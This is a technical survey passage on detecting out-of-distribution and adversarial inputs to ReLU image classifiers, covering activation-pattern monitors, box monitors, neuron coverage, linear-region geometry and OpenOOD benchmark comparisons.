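| 0.2 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 101 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 111 | 2 |
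| 1.8 | 110 | 1 |

The input 1.8 is farther from 0.2 than 1.2 is, but its pattern is closer to that of 0.2. A detector that uses only the last layer can't distinguish 0.2 from 1.8, because the third neuron is off for both.

*On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks* (Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues, 2025) measures how often this happens along straight lines between MNIST images of different digits. It divides the largest Hamming distance from the starting pattern by the total number of flips along the line, then subtracts the result from 1. In the example, this gives 1 − 2/3, or 1/3. A value of zero means no folding. Networks with one hidden layer always have a value of zero, because a straight line can cross each neuron's hyperplane only once.

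In networks with 60 neurons in two or three layers, 35% to 44% of the lines showed some folding, compared with 97% to 99% in networks with 600 neurons. The amount of folding on each line changed little. Lewandowski and colleagues didn't test detectors, and folding may be harmless if it brings together inputs that belong to the same class. But folding means that a small Hamming distance is weak evidence that two inputs are close.

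### Adding distance within a region

Scores based only on patterns also don't measure how far an input lies along a ray once the pattern stops changing. *Simple Calibration via Geodesic Kernels* (Dey, Xu and colleagues, 2022) combines a distance between patterns with a distance in input space. The pattern distance is computed over all paths that take one neuron from each layer, and equals the share of paths on which two inputs' patterns differ at one or more neurons. If the patterns match at 90% of the neurons in each of three layers, they match along 0.9³, or about 73%, of the paths, so the distance is about 0.27.

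For a new input, the method finds the nearest region that contains training data and replaces the network's affine function there with a Gaussian bump, centred on the average of the region's training inputs. Far from that centre, the bump fades and a small constant dominates, so the predicted probabilities return to the class frequencies in the training data. This removes the false confidence that unbounded regions cause. Dey and colleagues report well-calibrated probabilities on tabular data and images, with most of the original accuracy preserved. However, most occupied regions in image networks hold only one training example, so a preset constant determines the width of their bumps.

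### Training a network to reject empty regions

Region density can also guide training. In *A Novel Data Augmentation Technique for Out-of-Distribution Sample Detection using Compounded Corruptions*, Hebbalaguppe, Ghosal and colleagues (2022) add a reject class to the classifier and train it on artificial anomalies. They paste a patch from one training image into an image of another class, then corrupt the result with effects such as noise, blur or fog. The anomaly score is the probability of the reject class, so the detector doesn't use activation patterns when scoring an input.

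The regions serve to explain why the method works. Following Ji and colleagues, Hebbalaguppe and colleagues regard a region without training data as unreliable. They trained small networks on two interlocking crescents of points and measured the total area of the regions that held no training point but that the network still assigned, at least partly, to one of the crescents:

| Artificial anomalies | Accepted area without training data |
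|---|---|
| None | 5.65 |
| Mixing only | 8.20 |
| Corruption only | 0.40 |
| Corruption, then mixing | 5.66 |
| Mixing, then corruption | 0.37 |

The first network has no reject class, so it must accept every empty region. Corruption alone accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and the results on images are similar. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 over the unfamiliar datasets was 2.0% with corruption alone and 1.6% with both steps. On CIFAR-100, the full method had an FPR95 of 2.9%, compared with 11.2% for the next best method tested. It roughly doubled the training time per epoch on TinyImageNet, and it failed on adversarially altered images.

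Hebbalaguppe and colleagues think the same explanation holds for images, but the area measure doesn't transfer easily. Although a region without training data is suspicious in two dimensions, nearly every ordinary test image falls in such a region of an image classifier. A classifier that rejected all of these images would be useless.

### Region geometry or density

How well these detectors work doesn't depend much on the exact regions. For ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, the best width ρ was usually 16. At that width, a pattern that differs in one neuron has a weight of 0.998, and one that differs in 16 neurons still has a weight of 0.61. The score therefore averages over very many regions, and crossing a single boundary hardly changes it. Olber and colleagues' thresholds don't follow the region boundaries in convolutional layers, yet their detector still works well on average.

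Density alone isn't enough to detect anomalous inputs. Ji and colleagues tested a residual flow, a separate model that estimates how likely an image is, and its AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 8.4%. It almost always assigned a higher likelihood to SVHN's house numbers than to photographs from CIFAR-10, the dataset it was trained on. The useful measure seems to be density among the features that the classifier has learned.

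Detectors can measure that density without using regions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scores an input by its distance to nearby training examples in the network's last hidden layer, after rescaling every feature vector to the same length. In *Neuron Activation Coverage*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) combine each neuron's value with its influence on the output and record which of the resulting values the training data cover. They report better results than 21 earlier methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

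Some evidence favors on-off patterns. A Gaussian process bases its uncertainty on distance from the training data. With the numerical features of the same ResNet50, it reached only 47.3% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, while the region bound reached 91.5%. Reducing each neuron to one bit may help because it keeps a few extreme values from dominating the distance. However, the two methods differ in many other ways. A fair test would apply the same Gaussian weighting to the last layer's values instead of its bits, but Ji and colleagues left density in continuous features to future work. Without that comparison, density in a learned representation is the simpler explanation for their results.

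## Boxes around hidden values

Activation patterns leave out how strongly each neuron is on or off. To keep this information, a detector can store the smallest and largest value that each neuron took on the training data. The ranges of several neurons together form a box with one dimension per neuron, so two neurons give a rectangle.

### The box monitor

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, proposed a runtime monitor that draws such boxes around the training data. Engineers build it in three steps:

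1. Run the training inputs through the network and collect the values of a late layer for every input that the network classifies correctly.
2. Within each class, group these lists of values into clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres. Add clusters until another one hardly tightens the groups.
3. For each cluster, store the smallest and largest value of every neuron.

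The monitor warns if a new input's values lie outside every box of the predicted class. It can check several layers, in which case it accepts an input only if every layer's values fall in a box.

The clusters matter because a single box around all the data can include combinations of values that never occurred together. If two neurons are always either both near 0 or both near 1, that box also accepts (0, 1), but separate boxes around the two clusters reject it.

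Checking a box takes two comparisons per neuron, so large layers are not a problem. When Henzinger and colleagues tried the decision-diagram monitor on a layer of 84 neurons, it ran out of memory. On a layer of 40 neurons, it took 48 seconds to build and 17 seconds to check 10,000 MNIST images. The box monitor covered four layers and took 8 seconds to build and 2 seconds to check the images, although the build time seems to leave out clustering, which took about 159 seconds more.

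To test the monitor, Henzinger and colleagues trained networks on some of a dataset's classes and used the others as unfamiliar inputs. Adding test images of the known classes to the boxes eliminated the false warnings and often barely changed how many unfamiliar images the monitor caught. The original boxes were therefore probably slightly too small. For MNIST with five known classes, enlarging every box by 9% was enough to avoid false warnings, but they found this figure using the test images.

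Other shapes, such as "octagons", can fit the data more closely. Octagons also limit the sums and differences of each pair of neurons. Checking them took 121 seconds, compared with 2 for boxes, and octagons on one layer detected fewer unfamiliar digits than boxes on four layers, with more false warnings. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* also considered more flexible polyhedra but used boxes, partly because storing and checking them takes little memory and computation.

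### Which inputs a box accepts

A box is a simple shape in the space of hidden values, but the set of accepted inputs, those whose hidden values fall inside the box, can be complicated. Yahiaoui and colleagues worked out this set for ReLU networks. Within one linear region, each limit on a neuron's pre-activation is a linear inequality in the input, so the accepted inputs in that region form a convex polyhedron. The whole accepted set is a union of these polyhedra.

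Suppose three training inputs to the three-neuron network form one cluster:

| Training input | First pre-activation | Second | Third | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.3) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 111 |
| (0.4, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 111 |
| (0.5, 0.6) | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 110 |
| Range | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.6 | −0.1 to 0.5 | |

The box accepts an input if x₁ is between 0.2 and 0.5, x₂ is between 0.2 and 0.6, and x₁ + x₂ is between 0.5 and 1.1. The line x₁ + x₂ = 1 divides the accepted inputs into a hexagon in the region of 111 and a small triangle in the region of 110.

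The accepted set has two pieces because only the third neuron's range includes both negative and positive values. If n neurons have such a range, the box allows at most 2ⁿ activation patterns, so the set has at most 2ⁿ pieces. Many of these patterns may be impossible, so the actual number is usually smaller. This limit applies only when the box covers every neuron in the network. If the box covers only the last layer, earlier neurons can still switch on or off, which can produce many more pieces.

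The two pieces in the example join into one convex shape, but in a deeper network the inequalities can change from region to region, so the accepted set can be nonconvex or split into separate parts.

Boxes can also stop a monitor from accepting inputs arbitrarily far from the data. Yahiaoui and colleagues proved that the set accepted by a box over all layers is bounded exactly when the first layer's weight matrix has rank equal to the number of input dimensions, so that any change to the input changes at least one first-layer value. They expect this condition to hold almost always, because first layers often have more neurons than the network has input dimensions. But it fails for a first layer with 100 neurons and 784 input pixels.

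It also matters whether the box uses values from before or after the ReLU. Henzinger and colleagues used the layer's output. With that choice, the third neuron would output 0 for both (0.51, 0.51) and (3, 4), so it couldn't help tell them apart.

### Ignoring rare values

One unusual training input can make a box much larger. If a neuron's values lie between 0 and 1 for a thousand images and reach 5 for one more, the box accepts any value up to 5 for that neuron.

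Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, replaced each neuron's minimum and maximum with a range that covers about 95% of a Gaussian distribution fitted to its values. Few ordinary inputs put every neuron within its narrower range; with 100 independent neurons, only 0.6% would. The monitor therefore counts how many neurons are within range and warns if the number is too low.

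An earlier version of this monitor used one range per neuron and class. The new version clusters each class with k-means, then compares an input with the nearest clusters. Hashemi and colleagues aimed to catch wrong predictions, so they left out unfamiliar images that the network classified correctly. They set the threshold so that 10% of correctly classified ordinary images triggered a warning.

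On CIFAR-10, clustering raised the share of misclassified ordinary images that the monitor caught from 5.2% to 21.7%. A monitor that flagged a random 10% of images would catch 10% of the errors, so the monitor did worse than chance without clustering and about twice as well as chance with it. On traffic signs, clustering raised the share from 21.7% to 49.9%. The earlier monitor, which used a different layer, caught 10.8% of the errors on CIFAR-10 and 41.1% on traffic signs.

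A single Gaussian distribution fitted jointly to all the neurons can also capture how they vary together. It caught 24.2% of the CIFAR-10 errors without clusters, and splitting the data into three clusters reduced this to 16.2%.

### From a warning to a score

In Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring, Yahiaoui and colleagues turned the box monitor into a detector that gives a graded score. They also used one set of values to form clusters and another to build boxes, because clustering works poorly when each input has thousands of values.

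In a fully connected ReLU network, the method clusters training inputs of the same class by the Hamming distance between their activation patterns. Inputs in a cluster then have the same on/off state at most neurons, so few ranges include both signs and each box covers fewer regions. The algorithm merges clusters based on the distance between their two most distant members, which keeps the clusters compact. For image classifiers, the number of clusters per class is the square root of the number of training images in that class, or about 70 for the 5,000 images in each CIFAR-10 class.

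Convolutional layers need a different treatment. Such a layer applies the same neuron at many positions in an image, and the results for one neuron form a channel. Shifting an object by a few pixels can change the bit at many positions. The method therefore records three numbers for each channel:

- The activation fraction is the share of positions where the pre-activation is positive. If 12 of 16 positions are on, the fraction is 0.75, wherever those positions are.
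- The minimum is the lowest pre-activation in the channel.
- The maximum is the highest pre-activation in the channel.

The boxes use all three numbers and the values of the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores, while the clusters use only the activation fractions.

The method then measures how far a new input falls outside a box in one of two ways. The exceedance count is the number of values outside their ranges, while the exceedance distance adds up how far outside they are. For several boxes, it takes the lowest score within the class. The box from the example gives:

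| Input | Pattern | Pre-activations | Count | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.45, 0.45) | 111 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.51, 0.51) | 110 | 0.51, 0.51, −0.02 | 1 | 0.01 |
| (0.9, 0.05) | 111 | 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 2 | 0.55 |
| (3, 4) | 110 | 3, 4, −6 | 3 | 11.8 |
| (600, 900) | 110 | 600, 900, −1499 | 3 | 2,997.8 |

A pattern monitor would accept all five inputs, because both patterns occur in the training data. The count separates the first four inputs. It can't exceed the number of monitored values, so it gives the last two inputs the same score, while the distance keeps growing.

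For images, however, the method divides most groups of values by their length before building boxes. Yahiaoui and colleagues justify this by better results in earlier distance-based detectors. Dividing by length is not an affine operation, so the accepted pieces generally have curved sides and are no longer polyhedra. It also discards much of the information about scale that the boxes were meant to keep. In the three-neuron network, the division turns both (300, 400) and (3000, 4000) into about (0.35, 0.47, −0.81).

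The last step averages the score over classes, since the predicted class may be wrong:

score = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + p_K s_K

Here pₖ is the network's probability for class k and sₖ is the input's score against that class's boxes. Suppose sₖ is 10 for the predicted class and 300 for one other class. The average is 12.9 if the network is 99% sure of its prediction and 126 if it is 60% sure. The final score therefore depends on the classifier's confidence as well as on the boxes.

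### On-off information compared with values

Yahiaoui and colleagues tested each kind of information separately, with the exceedance count as the score. Activation fractions depend only on which positions are on or off, whereas the minimum, the maximum and the penultimate features are values. The AUROCs were:

| Values in the box | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near |
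|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation fractions | 95.8% | 90.2% | 87.2% | 72.1% |
| Channel minima | 94.3% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 77.9% |
| Channel maxima | 93.3% | 89.7% | 87.5% | 75.8% |
| Penultimate features | 92.5% | 90.0% | 83.5% | 79.6% |
| All of them | 94.5% | 90.7% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

On-off information alone worked best for far anomalies on CIFAR-10, ahead of all four kinds of value combined. For near anomalies on CIFAR-100, it was the worst choice by 3.7 percentage points. This may be because photographs of unfamiliar but similar classes switch on the same channels about as often as the training images do, and differ mainly in how strongly the channels respond.

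The 7.5-point gap between activation fractions and penultimate features overstates the advantage of values, because the two come from different layers. On CIFAR-100, adding earlier layers to the penultimate features raised the AUROC for far anomalies from 83.5% to as much as 90.0%, but lowered it for near anomalies from 79.6% to as little as 76.2%. Early layers respond to colors, edges and textures, which help distinguish a handwritten digit from photographs but not one kind of animal from another. The minima are a fairer comparison because they come from the same convolutional layers as the fractions, and they were still 5.9 points better on near anomalies.

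Linear regions motivate clustering by on-off information, but clustering by other information worked about as well. When Yahiaoui and colleagues used minima, maxima or penultimate features instead, no AUROC changed by more than 1.4 points, and all three alternatives were slightly better for near anomalies on CIFAR-100.

### Results on OpenOOD

Yahiaoui and colleagues evaluated the method on OpenOOD, a benchmark with fixed datasets and trained classifiers. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) extended it to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, because inconsistent tests had made progress hard to track. ImageNet-1K has 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-200 uses 200 of them. For ImageNet-1K, the far anomalies include textures and iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals. The near anomalies come from SSB-hard and NINCO, two collections whose classes resemble ImageNet's.

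The table gives AUROCs for the class-averaged exceedance count and three other detectors. SCALE rescales the penultimate features before computing a score from the logits.

| Training data | Anomalies | Box score | SCALE | Nearest neighbors | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 94.5% | 86.4% | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 88.7% | 81.4% | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 94.8% | 94.0% | 93.2% | 90.1% |
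| ImageNet-1K | Far | 95.1% | 96.5% | 90.2% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 90.7% | 84.8% | 90.6% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.0% | 81.0% | 80.2% | 80.3% |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 83.6% | 84.8% | 81.6% | 83.3% |
| ImageNet-1K | Near | 78.6% | 81.4% | 71.1% | 76.0% |

The box score did well on far anomalies, and its distance-based version reached 95.1% on CIFAR-10. On near anomalies, it performed about as well as plain softmax confidence for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, and SCALE did better than it on three of the four datasets.

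SCALE's low results on CIFAR-10 may be misleading. Yahiaoui and colleagues took them from earlier publications. They list a mean of 86.4% across the four far datasets, but their detailed figures for three of those datasets average 95.1%, so the fourth would have to be about 60%.

Much of the performance on ImageNet-1K comes from averaging over classes. With only the predicted class's boxes, the count had an AUROC of 91.8% on far anomalies and 75.5% on near ones, slightly worse than softmax confidence. On CIFAR-10, where predictions are usually clear, averaging made almost no difference.

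The method is also fast. For CIFAR-100, preparation took 60 seconds, including 46 seconds to run the network on the training images. Scoring the test set took 0.8 seconds on top of the 4 seconds needed to classify it. Yahiaoui and colleagues didn't tune the method on the benchmark's validation data, and they report competitive results on transformers too.

### Coverage of individual values

Neuron activation coverage, the method of Liu and colleagues, uses values without any regions, clusters or boxes. It first computes a state for each neuron:

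state = σ(α × z × ∂D/∂z)

Here z is the neuron's output, and D measures how far the predicted class probabilities are from being equal. The derivative ∂D/∂z measures how much the neuron affects D. The parameter α controls the steepness of the logistic function σ.

The method then builds a histogram of each neuron's states on the training data. If κ is the density of training states near a new input's state, the neuron's coverage is

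min(κ, r) / r

where r is the density that counts as full coverage. The method averages coverage over the neurons in a layer and adds up the layers. A low total marks the input as anomalous.

Unlike a box, a histogram can have gaps. If a neuron's training states all lie between 0 and 0.2 or between 0.8 and 1, a single box accepts 0.5, but the histogram gives it zero coverage. However, coverage treats each neuron separately. If two neurons are always both low or both high in training, an input that makes one low and the other high still gets full coverage, whereas clustered boxes would reject it.

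With the same classifiers that Yahiaoui and colleagues used, coverage detected far anomalies with an average AUROC of 94.6% for CIFAR-10, 87.0% for CIFAR-100 and 95.3% for ImageNet-1K, compared with 94.5%, 88.7% and 95.1% for the box score. The two methods describe the training data very differently but perform almost equally well, which suggests that neither the boxes nor the regions behind the clusters are essential.

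Liu and colleagues object that on-off states throw away useful detail about how a neuron's values are distributed. But in their own experiments, coverage worked better when they did not use the values alone. In one late part of an ImageNet classifier, multiplying the raw outputs by the derivative reduced the FPR95 on iNaturalist photographs from 35.7% to 16.6%. The derivative also depends on the network's confidence, so this method, like the class-averaged box score, combines hidden values with confidence.

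Coverage is more sensitive to its settings than the box score is. With one layer on CIFAR-10, raising the steepness α from 100 to 1,000 cut the AUROC from 93.2% to 54.7%. Liu and colleagues chose the settings using validation data.

### Standings in 2026

SCALE remains a strong baseline on OpenOOD's far anomalies. In *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), it separated ImageNet-1K from iNaturalist with an AUROC of 98.0%, compared with 95.8% for the next best of four methods. However, no detector is best overall. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that several established detectors do well only on particular datasets, and that its own method isn't the best on every dataset either.

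The choice of classifier also matters, so newer evaluations use more classifiers. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) runs the ImageNet benchmark on ten, including convolutional networks and transformers.

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) set a much harder test in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. They searched ImageNet's validation set for photographs that belong to none of its 1,000 classes, such as one of a Denison barb (a freshwater fish) labelled as an electric ray. They found 655, all of which human checkers had originally judged to belong to an ImageNet class. They then tested 21 detectors on eight classifiers. The best combination had an FPR95 of 64.4%, so it accepted almost two thirds of the anomalies.

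These are some of the AUROCs on the new images:

| Detector | ResNet50 | SwinV2-B | ViT-B/16 | EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 71.8% | 71.7% | 75.5% | 74.4% |
| SCALE | 71.9% | 46.7% | 80.4% | 63.9% |
| Neuron activation coverage | 55.0% | 67.5% | 79.2% | 70.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 74.2% | 77.9% | 81.1% | 84.2% |

With a ResNet50, SCALE was no better than softmax confidence and coverage was only slightly better than chance, although both had exceeded 95% on far anomalies with this type of network. Mahalanobis distance and its variants, including the "++" versions that first rescale every feature vector to the same length, had the lowest FPR95 on six of the eight classifiers. Their lead was often small, and with 655 images, chance alone can shift an FPR95 by almost four points.

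In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), Mahalanobis++ also has only a narrow lead on the standard ImageNet datasets. With one classifier, its average AUROC was 91.3%, compared with 90.2% for GEN, which uses only the predicted probabilities.

Errors in the older datasets make detectors look worse than they are. Many supposedly unfamiliar images contain an object from an ImageNet class, so a detector is right to accept them. For the EVA02-L classifier, Rozumnyi and colleagues found that using cleaned samples of 11 popular datasets reduced the average of the best FPR95s from 22.6% to 12.2%. On SSB-hard, the best FPR95 fell from 33.1% to 24.0%. They did not test box scoring, so its performance on the new images is unknown.

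## The geometry around an input

Pattern monitors, density scores and boxes all compare a new input with stored training data. Other methods use only the boundaries around the input. They measure the distance to the nearest boundary, the density of boundaries nearby, or the size of the input's region. These measurements can reveal anomalies only if boundaries are arranged differently around unusual inputs than around ordinary ones.

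### Distance to the nearest boundary

For a first-layer neuron with weights w and bias b, the distance from an input x to the hyperplane where the neuron switches is

|w · x + b| / ‖w‖

which is the size of the neuron's pre-activation divided by the length of its weight vector. The smallest of these distances over the whole layer is the distance to the nearest boundary. In the three-neuron network, the distances are:

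| Input | To x₁ = 0 | To x₂ = 0 | To x₁ + x₂ = 1 | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.3) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| (0.51, 0.51) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| (0.9, 0.05) | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| (3, 4) | 3 | 4 | 4.24 | 3 |

If the training inputs lie close to (0.2, 0.3), both (0.9, 0.05) and (3, 4) are anomalies, but (0.9, 0.05) is much closer to a boundary than the training inputs are, and (3, 4) is much farther from one. A small distance mainly means that a slight change to the input would alter its activation pattern. A large distance means that the input is deep inside a large region, as inputs far from the data often are.

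For deeper neurons, the formula also has to account for the earlier layers. Within the input's region, those layers compute a single affine map Ax + c. Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *SplineCam*, use this to write each deeper boundary as an equation in the input, w · (Ax + c) + b = 0. The distance to it is therefore

|w · (Ax + c) + b| / ‖Aᵀw‖

The denominator measures how steeply the neuron's pre-activation changes with the input. A deeper neuron's boundary can bend outside the region, so some of these distances may be wrong, but the smallest is exact because no boundary bends inside it. Applying a ReLU to the output h₁ + 2h₂ − h₃ creates a deeper boundary 0.08 from (0.2, 0.3), closer than any of the original three.

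The calculation needs a slope vector for every neuron, which takes a lot of computation in a network with millions of them. Nearly every input to a large network is also very close to some boundary, since, as Hanin and Rolnick found, the average distance shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of neurons.

### Density, width and neighbors

Local region density is the number of regions in a small ball around the input, or the number of boundaries that a path crosses per unit of length. Counting regions in a high-dimensional ball is infeasible, so researchers usually take two points and divide the Hamming distance between their patterns by the ordinary distance between them. This takes only two forward passes, but it misses any neuron that switches and then switches back. In the folding network with patterns 100, 101, 111 and 110, the path from 0.2 to 1.8 crosses three boundaries, but the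 patterns at its ends differ in only one bit, so the estimate is 0.6 boundaries per unit instead of 1.9.

*Cracking Open the Black Box* (Cole, 2024), a Colorado State University dissertation, describes an algorithm that measures a region's width along any chosen line. Starting from the input, the algorithm takes a step along the line. If the activation pattern stays the same, it moves forward; otherwise, it halves the step and tries again. It stops when it has two points less than 10⁻¹⁰ apart whose patterns differ in one bit. Repeating the search in the opposite direction finds the other side of the region.

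Exact widths are slow to compute for large networks. On ResNet-18, an image classifier, 16 graphics processors took about 1,400 seconds to measure 1,000 widths, or about 22 seconds of processor time per width. Cole gives 0.045 seconds, but this is the number of widths measured per second of processor time. Estimating density from one pair of points took about 0.03 seconds.

Finding a region's neighbors is harder still, because it requires solving an optimization problem for each neuron. For ResNet-18, Cole counts 1.6 million inequalities, each in 150,528 input values, so just writing them down would take about 240 billion coefficients.

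### Exact slices with SplineCam

SplineCam avoids these costs by computing the regions on a flat two-dimensional slice of the input space. The user chooses a polygon, often on the plane through three images, and the algorithm works through the network layer by layer:

1. Each first-layer neuron's hyperplane crosses the slice in a straight line. The algorithm finds where these lines meet each other and the edges of the polygon.
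2. It connects the meeting points into a graph and searches for the smallest closed loops. Each loop is the outline of one region.
3. Within each region, it computes the affine map of the layers so far and uses it to draw the next layer's boundaries as straight lines. It then cuts the region along them and repeats the process for the remaining layers.

SplineCam's result is exact up to rounding and includes each region's area, shape and affine map. If n lines cross a polygon, they create at most on the order of n² regions, which have about four sides on average. For one layer of 1,000 neurons with 8,002 inputs, SplineCam found 132,000 regions in 134 seconds. For VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, it took about seven minutes to find 1,000 regions, which is too slow for checking inputs as they arrive.

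A slice also shows only two of the many directions in which an input could change. Humayun and colleagues found that the statistics varied little between randomly oriented slices through the same point, so one slice may often be enough to estimate local density.

However, density depends heavily on the architecture. On the same slice of MNIST, a fully connected network had 318 regions and a convolutional network with slightly fewer parameters had 8,814. Adding altered copies of the training images to VGG11's training also made its regions around test images much denser. A detector would therefore need a separate threshold for each trained network. Humayun and colleagues also found that the regions around both training and test images became denser during training. This is encouraging for detection, but they didn't test whether density separates ordinary inputs from anomalies.

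### Detecting adversarial images from individual neurons

In *Dual Graphs of Polyhedral Decompositions for the Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Jamil, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested whether activation patterns in ResNet-50 can reveal adversarial images. They altered each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel value by the same small amount, up or down, whichever increases the classifier's error. They also used DAmageNet, an existing collection of altered ImageNet images that fool many different classifiers.

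The detector selects neurons that are in one state for at least a share λ of the original images and in the other state for at least the same share of the altered images. It accepts a new image as original if at least half of the selected neurons are in the state typical of originals.

No neuron separated the FGSM images from the originals at a threshold λ of 0.78 or higher. At 0.77, five of the network's roughly 6.3 million neurons qualified, and by voting they classified 83% of validation images correctly. Lowering λ to 0.51 added many weaker neurons, which together raised the accuracy to 91.1%. Jamil and colleagues chose 0.54, which needed far fewer neurons than 0.51, and reached 89.8% on test images. A separate detector for DAmageNet reached 90.8%.

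These are detection tests on images that the detector had not seen. But the FGSM detector rejected about 14% of the original validation images while catching 96% of the altered ones. If one image in a thousand were adversarial, it would raise almost 150 false alarms for each attack it caught. It was also trained and tested on the same type of attack. Jamil and colleagues leave open whether it detects adversarial images in particular or any unfamiliar image.

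The "dual graph" in the title links each region to its neighbors, but the detector uses individual bits rather than these links, so its success provides little evidence about the shape of the regions.

*Hamming Similarity and Graph Laplacians for Class Partitioning and Adversarial Image Detection*, a follow-up by Jamil, Liu and colleagues (2023), first examined how patterns separate ordinary classes. It compared images by the Hamming distance between 1,000 selected bits of their patterns, then divided the images into two groups, keeping the most similar ones together. For tench (a fish) and thunder snakes, the groups matched the true classes for 60% of test images in the first ReLU layer and 99% in the last.

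The same paper then trained a linear classifier to separate original from adversarial images, using bits from the last ReLU layer. It added two stronger attacks, projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small gradient steps, and Carlini–Wagner, which searches for a very small change that fools the network. For comparison, another linear classifier used the 2,048 numerical features of the network's penultimate layer. On images from 100 random classes, the accuracies were:

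| Attack | 1,000 bits | 2,048 bits | 2,048 numerical features |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAmageNet | 97.8% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| FGSM | 93.5% | 98.1% | 96.3% |
| PGD | 91.7% | 97.0% | 90.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 95.8% | 99.2% | 96.2% |
| All four | 95.9% | 97.9% | 94.2% |

The bits appear to do better than the numerical features, but the published procedure has a possible flaw. It selects the most informative bits separately for original and adversarial images, then combines the two sets as if they described the same neurons. If the selections differ, the same column holds one neuron's bits for original images and another's for adversarial images. The classifier could then separate the groups even if the attack had no effect on the patterns. One would also have to know whether a test image was adversarial before choosing which bits to use. The numerical features don't have this problem because they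 needed no selection. The 2022 detector uses the same neurons for every image, so it is more reliable evidence.

### Region density around adversarial images

For each image, Cole's method picks random directions and, along each, takes two points on opposite sides of the image, both at distance ε from it. It divides the Hamming distance between the two points' activation patterns by 2ε and averages the result over the directions. A higher average means more boundaries and smaller regions nearby.

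Cole applied this to 6,200 ImageNet images and their DAmageNet versions, using ResNet-18 and 50 directions per image:

| Radius ε | Pairs in which the adversarial image had the lower density |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 61% |
| 0.1 | 85% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 16 | 75% |
| 64 | 37% |
| 512 | 62% |

Near the image, regions tended to be larger around the adversarial version than around the original. DAmageNet's images were made without ResNet-18, so the difference isn't limited to the network under attack. In small networks, Cole found small, thin regions concentrated along the boundaries between classes, and suggests that the original images may lie closer to such boundaries than the adversarial ones.

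The 87% is the share of pairs in which the adversarial image had a lower density than its original. It is not a detection rate, because a deployed system doesn't have the original to compare with. Across all 6,200 pairs, the densities of adversarial and original images overlapped so much that Cole considers it necessary to examine one pair at a time. An AUROC, which compares randomly chosen images from the two groups, would probably be much lower.

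The attack may not be the only cause of the difference. The two images in a pair were about 496 units apart on average, or about 1.3 standard deviations for each of the 150,528 pixel values, while two unrelated images would differ by roughly 1.4. A useful control would be to change the originals by the same amount without trying to fool the classifier. The direction of the effect also depends on the radius. At ε = 64, the adversarial image had the higher density in most pairs, so a detector tuned at one radius could give the opposite result at another.

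### The polytope lens

Black and colleagues proposed the polytope lens as a way to interpret networks, not to detect anomalies. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Researchers therefore often look for directions (weighted combinations of neurons) that each represent one feature. But scaling up a hidden vector can change the network's prediction even though the vector's direction stays the same. When Black and colleagues scaled up the hidden values for a photograph of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah. They proposed that groups of neighboring regions could show where a direction keeps its meaning.

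This led to three predictions:

- A neuron or direction with several meanings should overlap with several groups of regions that each have a single meaning.
- Boundaries should be denser between inputs with different meanings than between similar ones.
- As a hidden vector grows or shrinks, the network's prediction should tend to change where the vector crosses many boundaries.

To test the first prediction, Black and colleagues clustered hidden values from InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2 small. Most clusters had a single recognizable meaning, such as a type of animal or strings of DNA. Clustering on-off patterns by Hamming distance also produced meaningful groups. One contained "http" and "https", and another contained different terms for patients in medical trials. GPT-2 uses a smooth activation function, so its patterns don't mark exact regions.

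These clusters show that similar inputs have similar patterns, which is weaker than the prediction. A direct test would take one neuron with several meanings and check whether each meaning occupies its own group of regions. The raw values also gave meaningful clusters without using regions, and most of the directions that Black and colleagues found with a standard factorization method had a single meaning.

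For the second prediction, they measured boundary density between pairs of images in InceptionV1 by dividing Hamming distance by ordinary distance in a hidden layer. In the trained network, density was lower between images of the same class than between images of different classes. The difference was larger in layers closer to the output and absent in an untrained network, so training produced it.

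The difference was small, although the test gave a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶. With enough pairs, even a slight difference can produce a very small p-value. If the two groups were equally large and normally distributed, the reported test statistic would mean that a same-class pair had the lower density about 68% of the time. The result shows a correlation between boundaries and classes, but it doesn't test whether density can identify an unfamiliar image. The measurement also requires a second image for comparison.

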